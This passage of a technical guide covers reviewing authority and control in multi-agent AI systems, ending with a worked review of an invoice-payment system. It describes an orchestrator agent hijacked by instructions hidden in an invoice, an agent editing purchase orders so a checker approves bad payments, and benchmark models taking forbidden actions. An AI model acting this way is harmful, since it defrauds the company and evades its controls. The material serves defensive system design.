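STECA is a related method for finding gaps in an early description of a system. The published descriptions covered four enforcement mechanisms (access control, lists of allowed commands, automated tests and sandboxing) but named nobody responsible for writing the rules for each one. They also named someone who could expand a deployment but nobody who could cut it back. Carlucci and colleagues point out that companies may have assigned these jobs without saying so publicly. The same omissions in an internal design document would leave blanks in the table for step 2.

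Their STPA analysis covered the case where an order to shut down an agent arrives after the harm is done. This could happen because the order waits for an internal decision or the warning sits in a queue. The person giving the order would have formal authority to stop the agent but no real authority over what it did in the meantime.

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), looks for harm that builds up through ordinary variations in work, with no single failure. In the model of the company, one function set the policies for the developer, the agent, the code reviewer and the monitoring system. Pressure to work faster could therefore weaken all four controls at the same time. The analysis also suggested that a human reviewer who first reads the agent's written explanation of its code may check that the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently.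 Both patterns are hypotheses, since confirming them would require observing people at work. FRAM also assumes that nobody is trying to evade the controls.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA. The tool's controllers include a language model, a voting mechanism, a gate on exporting reports and an on-call engineer. The hazards included a model call missing from the logs, governing rules that change between runs, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. Each hazard suggests a question for other systems. For example, if the rules can change between runs, reviewers should check whether a stored approval records which version applied.

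An STPA requirement has no effect until something enforces it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong et al., 2026) shows how to link requirements to enforcement, using the example of a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. When a medical appointment clashes with a meeting, the agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to colleagues.

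The analysis starts with the people affected. The user values privacy, so the loss is a leak of private information, and the requirement is that emails contain none unless the user authorises it. This requirement then becomes a rule about data, which is that nothing private to the recipient may flow into the email tool. Software outside the agent intercepts each tool call and can block it, require a further step, allow it or ask the user to confirm.

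Doshi and colleagues tested the design with Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy found no leaks with the rules in place, though it quickly found some without them. This is stronger evidence than a sample of test runs, but it applies only to a mathematical model of the design, and they had not yet built the intercepting software. The result also depends on labels that mark data as private or public. A component that can change these labels can get data past the rules, so reviewers should include whoever supplies the labels in the fault tree.

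### Failure modes and fault trees

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the components. Engineers list how each component can fail, how each failure would affect the system, how serious the effect would be and how anyone would notice. For the checker, the list might include giving no answer, approving everything and refusing everything. Reviewers need these cases for step 5.

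Many teams score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three. The product can rank a minor failure above a severe one. For example, a wrongful permanent deletion might score 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, and a delay in routine work 3 × 7 × 3 = 63. For consequential actions, reviewers should sort by severity first.

FMEA usually considers one failure at a time, so it can miss a deletion that happens only when two components go wrong together. A fault tree covers combinations because it works down from the deletion to everything that could cause it. Fault trees don't capture timing well, so an approval that was correct when given but harmful a day later is easier to find with STPA.

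Carlucci and colleagues decided against both FMEA and fault trees. They argue that FMEA is less suited to risks arising from how components interact. They also argue that fault trees trace harm to failed parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. The criticism of fault trees is weaker when the basic events are components working correctly, as in the trees for the backup system. Such a tree can include a checker that correctly applies its rules to a false record. A team that relies on fault trees still has to redraw them whenever a trigger from step 6 occurs.

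### Threat modelling

Threat modelling examines how an attacker could misuse a design. Engineers usually draw how data moves through the system and mark the trust boundaries, the places where data or commands pass between parts with different levels of trust. A common checklist is STRIDE, which the Microsoft engineers Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced in 1999. It stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

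Several of these threats can change who decides. An attacker who spoofs the checker can forge its approval, and one who tampers with the project register can get a genuine approval for the wrong folder. A denial-of-service attack can overload the checker to trigger its timeout exception. Repudiation matters after a deletion, when investigators need to prove who approved it.

Threat modelling can overlook authority that the design grants on purpose. If the maintenance agent is allowed to set expiry rules, it can destroy every backup using its own valid credential. Reviewers can correct for this by treating each trusted component in turn as the attacker, including the orchestrator and the administrator.

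Baek and colleagues offer a more detailed way to record threats to AI agents. For each threat, they note the part of the system it affects, the boundary through which it enters or spreads, the security property it violates and the kinds of system in which researchers have tested it. Engineers can start with the lists published by OWASP, a software security non-profit, and with ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI.

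The last item in Baek and colleagues' record is useful because evidence about attacks is uneven. In the 22 experimental studies and 11 benchmarks they examined, most tests involved single agents, and complex multi-agent systems received less attention. If a reviewer finds no published attack on an arrangement of agents, the reason may be that few people have tested it.

### Comparing the design with the running system

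Any of these methods can produce an out-of-date description of the system. To check, reviewers can use traces, which are records of model calls, messages, tool calls and credential use. For each deletion in the storage service's log, they look for a proposal, an approval and a permitted credential in the agents' logs. If the storage service recorded 412 deletions and the agents' logs account for 405, the other seven happened through some route that those logs don't cover. Reviewers start from the storage service's log because an agent that bypasses the runtime leaves no record in the runtime's log.

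Many systems don't keep good enough records for this. Hu found no audit trail of security events in 40 per cent of projects and only basic logs in another 35 per cent. Twenty per cent kept structured records of actions with details such as times and identities, and the remaining 5 per cent also protected those records against undetected changes. An agent's stated reasoning can't replace these records because, as Reid and colleagues note, agents sometimes act against it.

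Traces show only what has happened, so they don't reveal a key that an agent holds but has never used. Engineers can test for unused authority in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. They replace some agents with scripts that try every command those agents' tools and credentials allow, and the other agents with scripts that refuse everything.

Each agent either attempts or refuses, so three agents give 2³ = 8 combinations. In the corrected backup design, where every deletion needs the checker plus either the worker or the maintenance agent, four tests are enough.

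| Agents that attempt the deletion | Agents that refuse | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Worker and maintenance agent | Checker | The backup survives |
| Checker | Worker and maintenance agent | The backup survives |
| Worker and checker | Maintenance agent | The backup disappears |
| Maintenance agent and checker | Worker | The backup disappears |

If the worker and maintenance agent cannot delete the backup together, neither can delete it alone. If two agents can delete it, all three can. This assumes that an extra agent's cooperation never makes a deletion harder. In larger systems, engineers can take all the components outside each minimal path set to find the groups that should fail.

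These tests show what the runtime and the storage service enforce, but they would miss the registrar, whose false entry leads to a deletion only because the other agents act on it. Engineers therefore need a second series of tests in which one component gives a false output and all the others run as in production, with their real models and prompts. Reid and colleagues recommend simulations of this kind, with a malfunctioning agent, a failed tool or a broken communication channel. Engineers can also remove a component. If the results don't change without the checker, it may be approving everything.

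### Staged testing and validity

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages, so that mistakes are found while their consequences are still small. The first stage uses simplified simulations, and the second uses a sandbox with realistic constraints. The third is a pilot, in which the system does real work on a small scale with extra human oversight. The fourth is full deployment with continued monitoring. If results from two stages disagree, engineers should find out why before moving on. A successful pilot can be misleading, because the extra people may catch problems that nobody will catch after full deployment.

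At each stage, reviewers have to judge the validity of the evidence, meaning whether a test measures what they think it measures and supports the conclusion they want to draw. Reid and colleagues distinguish five types of validity.

| Type of validity | Question for a test of authority |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the tests cover every known way to delete a backup, including expiry rules and overwriting? |
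| Criterion | Do agents that pass the tests also make fewer wrongful deletions in use? |
| Construct | Does the checker's refusal rate show independent judgement, or does it refuse at random? |
| External | Does a result from a sandbox with 20 folders hold for a drive with 20,000? |
| Consequential | What will the company lose if it launches on the strength of a test that missed something? |

Agents behave differently from run to run, so one successful test proves little. If engineers plant a false closing date in 300 runs and see no wrongful deletion, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent (3/300) at the 95 per cent confidence level. Real conditions may also be harder than the simulation. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, with a larger factor for less trustworthy simulations.

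With no observed failures, that calculation gives zero whatever the factor. Multiplying the upper limit instead is more cautious, and a factor of 5 would then give 5 per cent. No company would accept that rate for permanent deletions, and getting the multiplied limit down to 0.01 per cent would take about 150,000 runs without a failure. For the worst actions, reviewers should therefore rely mainly on controls that the runtime or the outside service enforces, and use tests of agents' behaviour to look for surprises.

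### What current guidance asks for

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company, publishes five principles for designing agent systems. AWS's *Design principles* recommends that designers:

- divide work among specialised agents with explicit limits and "clear authority"
- make every action traceable from start to finish
- put prompts, tool lists, models and policies through review, testing and staged release, as they would with code
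- increase human oversight with the consequence of the action
- replace implicit assumptions about agents' behaviour with enforceable contracts.

This is sound advice, and several of the principles support the six steps. Designers cannot match oversight to consequences without a list of consequential actions. Versioned prompts and policies make it much easier to see who changed a rule. But none of the five principles covers working out which agents can cause an action alone. A company could follow all five and still build three specialised agents, each with clear authority to delete any backup.

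Hu's study of what developers build leaves the same gap. It classifies projects by how they create agents, how deep the hierarchy goes, how agents communicate, and how they handle approval, isolation and audit. These categories show whether an approval step exists, but not whether an agent can get round it. Strong isolation can also give false reassurance. All the projects that ran tools in containers, which separate a program from the rest of the computer, also had a policy engine, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Even with both, an agent can delete remote backups if it holds a valid storage key and the policy allows the command.

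Kazman, one of ATAM's developers, has since helped produce guidance that deals with authority more directly. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners and derived eight dimensions for assessing how an organisation establishes trust in AI-assisted software work. One dimension is the scope of agents' authority, rated on a five-level scale. They hypothesise that problems arise when this scope doesn't fit the other dimensions, such as oversight and containment, but leave this for others to test.

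The scale can help managers notice that they have given agents more freedom than their controls support. But it describes an organisation's overall position, so it can't show which agent can delete a backup alone. Companies could address this by also asking, in the reviews that AWS already recommends for prompts, tools and policies, whether a change lets any single agent cause a consequential action that previously needed two agents.

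## A worked review of an invoice payment system

Suppose a wholesale company wants AI agents to pay its suppliers. The company, its system and the figures below are invented, but the job is realistic. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents for checking invoices against purchase orders, finding duplicates and making payments.

Each month the company receives 2,000 invoices of up to $10,000, averaging $1,500, and wants to pay them without human approval. Larger invoices go to a finance manager and are outside the review. About 1 per cent of the smaller invoices, or 240 a year, are bad, meaning the company doesn't owe the money. The supplier may have charged the wrong price or billed twice, or a fraudster may have sent the invoice. The consequential action is paying a bad invoice, and the company requires that no single component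 or person can cause it.

The designers bring Designs A and B to the review, and Design C comes out of the discussion.

| Design | Path of an invoice |
|---|---|
| A | Invoice → orchestrator → payment service → bank |
| B | Invoice → orchestrator and checker, which must both approve → payment service → bank |
| C | Invoice → orchestrator → fixed rule inside the payment service → bank |

### Design A: the orchestrator holds the payment credential

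The orchestrator reads each invoice, looks up the purchase order (the company's record of what it ordered and at what price) and decides whether to pay. Its workers' only task is to write to suppliers about missing documents. The payment service is an ordinary program that passes instructions to the bank. Because the orchestrator holds the payment credential, the service accepts whatever the orchestrator sends.

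The reviewers first draw the system's boundary around the components that handle invoices. Within that boundary, {orchestrator} is the only decisive set, so the design fails the requirement.

The $10,000 limit applies to each payment, not to the total, so it offers less protection than it seems to. An attacker who gained control of the orchestrator by hiding instructions in an invoice could make it send 100 payments of $9,900, a total of $990,000, before anyone read the bank statement.

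### Design B: a second agent must also approve

Design B separates duties by adding a checker, a second agent that compares each invoice with its purchase order. The payment service pays only if both agents have signed their approval. If *O* and *C* stand for the orchestrator and the checker each doing its part, then on paper

bad payment = *O* and *C*.

The decisive set is {orchestrator, checker}, and each agent has a veto. The design no longer appears to meet the requirement once the reviewers look at what the two agents share.

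The first finding, from the purchasing system's permission list, is that the orchestrator can edit purchase orders. The designers gave it this access so that it could record part deliveries. Suppose the company ordered 40 chairs for $4,900 and the supplier bills $9,400. The orchestrator wrongly treats the difference as a typing error, changes the purchase order to $9,400 and proposes the payment. The checker finds that the invoice matches the purchase order and approves the payment. The orchestrator can therefore cause a bad payment on its own, even when there is no attack and the checker works as designed.

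Engineers can confirm this in a sandbox with a script that edits the order and then proposes the payment to the real checker. If they tested the checker only with an invoice that didn't match the order, it would correctly reject the payment, and they would miss the problem.

The second finding, from the list of accounts, is that five engineers share one deployment account that installs new prompts, code and models for both agents. Any of them, or anyone who steals the password, could make the orchestrator propose a false invoice and the checker approve it. An honest mistake could have a similar effect. For example, an engineer who wants both agents to ignore rounding differences might tell them to accept any difference "under 5", meaning five dollars, and both might read it as 5 per cent.

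If *D* stands for the deployment account, the result is now

bad payment = (*O* and *C*) or *O* or *D* = *O* or *D*.

Design B as submitted has two decisive sets, {orchestrator} and {deployment account}, so either component can still act alone. Design A has the same weakness in its deployment account.

### How much the second approval reduces mistakes

Even if the designers fix both faults, the two agents can still make the same mistake. Suppose each wrongly approves 2 per cent of bad invoices, so *p* = 0.02. If their errors are independent, the chance that both approve a bad invoice is

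0.02² = 0.0004.

If 30 per cent of each agent's errors have a cause that affects both (β = 0.3), the beta-factor model gives

0.3 × 0.02 + (0.7 × 0.02)² ≈ 0.0062.

The second approval therefore cuts the risk about threefold, from 0.02 to 0.0062. With 240 bad invoices a year, the company would pay about 4.8 of them under Design A and 1.5 under the repaired Design B. If the errors were independent, the second approval would cut the risk fiftyfold, and the company would pay about one bad invoice every ten years.

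Leaving the purchase orders unprotected would waste much of even this benefit. If the orchestrator "corrected" the order in a quarter of the cases where it was wrong, the chance of a bad payment would be

0.25 × 0.02 + 0.75 × 0.0062 ≈ 0.0097,

which is only about half the risk under Design A.

Both *p* and β are assumptions, and the available evidence is only a rough check on them. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested 12 models on office tasks, including payment fraud, in simulated company systems. Zhao and Lin removed a software check that would have blocked the forbidden action, so, as in Design A, only the agent's own judgement could prevent it. The two safest models took a forbidden action in about 0.9 per cent of the suspicious cases, the four safest in at most 3.7 per cent, and the worst in 37 per cent. An error rate of 2 per cent is therefore plausible for a good model, although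 Zhao and Lin warn that their rates are not estimates of risk in real use.

The error rate also depends on which records an agent can see. In a follow-up with six models, agents took forbidden actions in 3.5 per cent of runs when the records showed that they lacked permission, and in 10.3 per cent when the records that would have shown this were missing. Four tasks accounted for most of the difference, and three required a complete running total. Invoices can pose the same problem. If a supplier sends three $4,000 invoices against an $8,000 order, each looks acceptable to an agent that cannot see the other two.

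A checker's quality also depends on who builds it and how. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had people and AI models build systems that review supplier invoices against contracts and company policy, and scored them on 60 new invoices. Systems built by two people, who were allowed AI help, each scored 0.99 out of 1. Three built by Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.38. The score also covers how well a system justifies its answers, so it doesn't translate directly into *p*. In one round of improvement on this task, the model's own test score rose by 55 points while the score on the new invoices did not change.

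The company should therefore measure *p* on its actual agents, using bad invoices that their builders have not seen. If an agent refuses all of 150 bad invoices, its error rate is probably below 2 per cent (3/150). To show that both agents approve the same bad invoice less than 0.62 per cent of the time, the company would need to test about 480 bad invoices without a joint mistake.

For β, the closest evidence is the correlation between models' errors. If two agents each have error rate *p* and their errors have correlation φ, the chance that both are wrong is

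*p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*).

In Kohli's panel, the correlation between pairs of judges averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. At *p* = 0.02, the average gives a joint error rate of 0.0081, and the extremes give 0.0036 and 0.0122. The second approval would then cut the risk by a factor of 1.6 to 5.6. Kohli's judges compared sentences, so the correlation on invoices could fall outside this range.

Using a different model for the checker may help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7 per cent of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a different model raised this to 56.7 per cent, which still left more than two in five errors undetected. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the different model,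 so the improvement could have come from that model being a more capable reviewer rather than from combining different models.

### Design C: a fixed rule and protected records

The reviewers therefore ask for a design that depends less on two models making different mistakes. In Design C, a fixed rule in ordinary code replaces the checker. The payment service pays an invoice that the orchestrator proposes only if:

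- the supplier and bank account match the company's supplier register
- the warehouse has recorded the delivery
- the company has not already paid an invoice with the same number from that supplier
- the amount is within the payment limit.

The limit is the smaller of $10,000 and the purchase order's total minus what the company has already paid against it. Two payments of $4,000 use up the $8,000 order, so the service refuses the third. The service reserves the money when it starts each check.

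No agent can write to the purchase orders, delivery records or supplier register. If the orchestrator detects a partial delivery, it sends the warehouse a request to record it. The orchestrator and the payment service have separate deployment accounts, and a change to either requires a second person as well as its author. Any finance manager can still stop all payments immediately.

These changes remove both of Design B's single-member decisive sets. As long as the records and the rule are correct, the orchestrator cannot cause a bad payment, even if an attacker controls it. The reviewers then widen the boundary to include the people who write the records. A purchasing clerk and a warehouse clerk could enter a false order and a false delivery for a dishonest supplier, and the software would pay the invoice. These two clerks form a decisive set. In Designs A and B, a false purchase order from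 one clerk is enough. Two engineers acting together could also change the rule.

The number of ordinary mistakes the rule will catch is harder to estimate. The repaired Design B lets through 31 per cent of the orchestrator's wrong approvals (0.0062/0.02). Design C is better only if the rule lets through a smaller share, which depends on the kinds of mistakes the orchestrator makes. The rule catches every wrong price if the order is correct, but it misses a delivery in which half the chairs were broken if the warehouse recorded a full delivery. The reviewers assume that the rule lets through 10 per cent of wrong approvals. The chance of paying a bad invoice is then 0.002, or about one bad payment every two years.

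### New ways to fail

A mistake in a rule applies to every invoice. Suppose the company decides to accept price differences of up to 5 per cent or $50, whichever is smaller, and the programmer leaves out the $50. A supplier that sends 50 invoices a month for $8,000 each could add $400 to each and collect an extra $20,000 a month. An agent's random errors would not give the supplier such a reliable income.

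A correct rule can also become out of date. In one of Zhao and Lin's cases, a supervisor asks an agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The standing limit is 100,000, but a later notice lowers it to 50,000, so the right answer depends on whether the notice has taken effect. The rule in Design C therefore needs a start date and a reference to the policy behind it. When policies conflict, the newest document doesn't always take precedence. *TRACE* (2026), a system that traces users' corrections to faults in an agent's instructions, first checks whether one document explicitly replaces another. It then ranks approved documents above drafts and system-wide documents above local ones, and compares dates only after that.

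The rule will also block payments that the company owes. A supplier may add an agreed delivery charge that isn't on the order, or the warehouse may record Friday's delivery on Monday. Services such as cleaning produce no warehouse record, so the manager who ordered them has to confirm the work in a separate record. Late payments can cost the company discounts and annoy its suppliers.

Someone has to handle the blocked invoices, and this creates a second route to payment. If one clerk could approve them alone, that clerk would be a decisive set. Design C therefore requires one person to request an exception and a different person to approve it. Yu and colleagues tested a similar rule in their trading system. A person with the right to grant exceptions tried to approve their own request, and the service rejected the attempt.

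### What the protection costs

Besanson suggests choosing how strict a control should be by adding up the costs of blocking valid actions, letting harmful ones through, and having people review cases. The table applies this method to the three designs, leaving out late fees. The assumptions are that each agent refuses 3 per cent of valid invoices, again with β = 0.3 for the two agents in Design B, and that the rule separately refuses 6 per cent. Each blocked invoice takes six minutes of staff time at $60 an hour.

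| Yearly result | Design A | Design B with both faults fixed | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad invoices paid | 4.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss from paying them | $7,200 | $2,200 | $700 |
| Valid invoices blocked | 710 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Staff time for blocked invoices | $4,300 | $7,200 | $12,600 |
| Total | $11,500 | $9,400 | $13,300 |

Design C is the most expensive if the company counts only ordinary mistakes. Most of its cost comes from blocked invoices, so better records would help more than a better model. If accurate purchase orders and prompt delivery records halved the rule's wrongful refusals to 3 per cent, its total cost would fall to about $9,100, the lowest of the three.

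The case for Design C rests mainly on preventing rare, large losses. It costs $1,800 a year more than Design A. If it prevents the $990,000 attack, it is worth the extra money as long as the attack would otherwise happen more than about once in 550 years. If the bank also limited total payments to $200,000 a day and somebody noticed the attack within a day, that threshold would be about once in 110 years. The repaired Design B also gives some protection, but both of its agents read the same invoice, so one hidden instruction could reach both. These calculations leave out the cost of building Design C and the delay while engineers wait for a second approval.

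The 3 per cent figure for wrongful refusals may also be too low. In Zhao and Lin's tests, the two safest models left 12 and 16 per cent of legitimate tasks unfinished. More blocked invoices would raise costs and lengthen delays, because waiting times rise steeply when reviewers have little spare time.

### When Design A would be good enough

A small company might receive 40 invoices a month, averaging $250, from 12 regular suppliers. If 1 per cent are bad and the orchestrator wrongly approves 2 per cent of those, it pays one bad invoice about every ten years. A second approval could save only about $24 a year.

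Design A would be reasonable for this company if the bank paid only those 12 suppliers, limited payments to $1,000 each and $3,000 a day, and did not let any agent change these restrictions. If the owner reads the bank statement every week, a faulty or compromised orchestrator could pay out at most $15,000 over five working days. The money would go to firms the owner knows and can ask for a refund. The orchestrator could still cause a bad payment alone, so the owner would have to accept that risk in writing instead of claiming that the design divides authority.

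The wholesaler can't rely on limits this tight. It pays about $150,000 on an average working day, and its many suppliers change often.

### The review record

The record has to make sense to people who did not attend the meeting, including whoever later wants to change the system. GAO, the US federal government's auditor, revised its internal control standards in 2025 to call for a documented process for assessing significant changes, so that an organisation can adapt its controls quickly. The wholesaler's record, invented for this example, might read as follows.

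**System:** automatic payment of supplier invoices of up to $10,000, Design C.

The boundary includes the agents, the payment service, the company's records, and the staff who can change any of them. The administrator of the company's cloud account is outside the boundary and could override every control below.

**Actions and powers**

| Action | Who proposes and selects | Who can veto | What executes it | Who can change the rules | Smallest group that could misuse it |
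|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice | Orchestrator | Fixed rule; any finance manager | Payment service | Two engineers | A purchasing clerk and a warehouse clerk, with false records |
| Pay a blocked invoice | Accounts clerk | Finance manager | Payment service | Two engineers | The clerk and the manager |
| Change a supplier's bank account | Accounts clerk | Second clerk, who phones the supplier on the number already on file | Supplier register | Two engineers | Both clerks |
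| Change the orchestrator or the payment service | Engineer | Second engineer | Release system | Cloud administrator | Both engineers |

**Findings and conditions**

| Finding | Condition, due before launch | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator can edit purchase orders | Remove its access to change any record that the rule reads | Head of purchasing systems | Try an edit with the orchestrator's credential; the system refuses |
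| One deployment account can change both halves of the approval | Create separate accounts and require a second person for every release | Engineering lead | One engineer tries to release a harmless change alone; the release system refuses |
| Nothing limits total payments | Set a bank limit of $200,000 a day that no agent can change | Finance director | Submit payments above the limit in the bank's test system; the bank refuses the excess |
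| A mistake in the rule would affect every invoice | Have someone other than the programmer write test invoices from the company's policy | Internal auditor | Submit 500 bad invoices of the kinds that the rule covers; the service pays none |
| The payment service might pay if it cannot read a record | Treat a missing, late or unreadable answer as a refusal | Engineering lead | Switch off each record system in turn; the service pays nothing |

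The reviewers reject Designs A and B and accept Design C on two conditions. For the first month, the system may pay only invoices of up to $1,000, and an accounts clerk will check every payment the next day.

**Triggers for another review**

- Engineers change the orchestrator's model, prompt or tools.
- Any agent gains write access to a purchase order, a delivery record or the supplier register.
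- The company raises the $10,000 limit or the daily total.
- The company starts buying something that the rule doesn't cover, such as subscriptions.
- The rule blocks more than 10 per cent of invoices in a month, or a blocked invoice waits more than two working days.
- A temporary exception to any control lasts more than 30 days.
- The system pays a bad invoice, whatever the amount.
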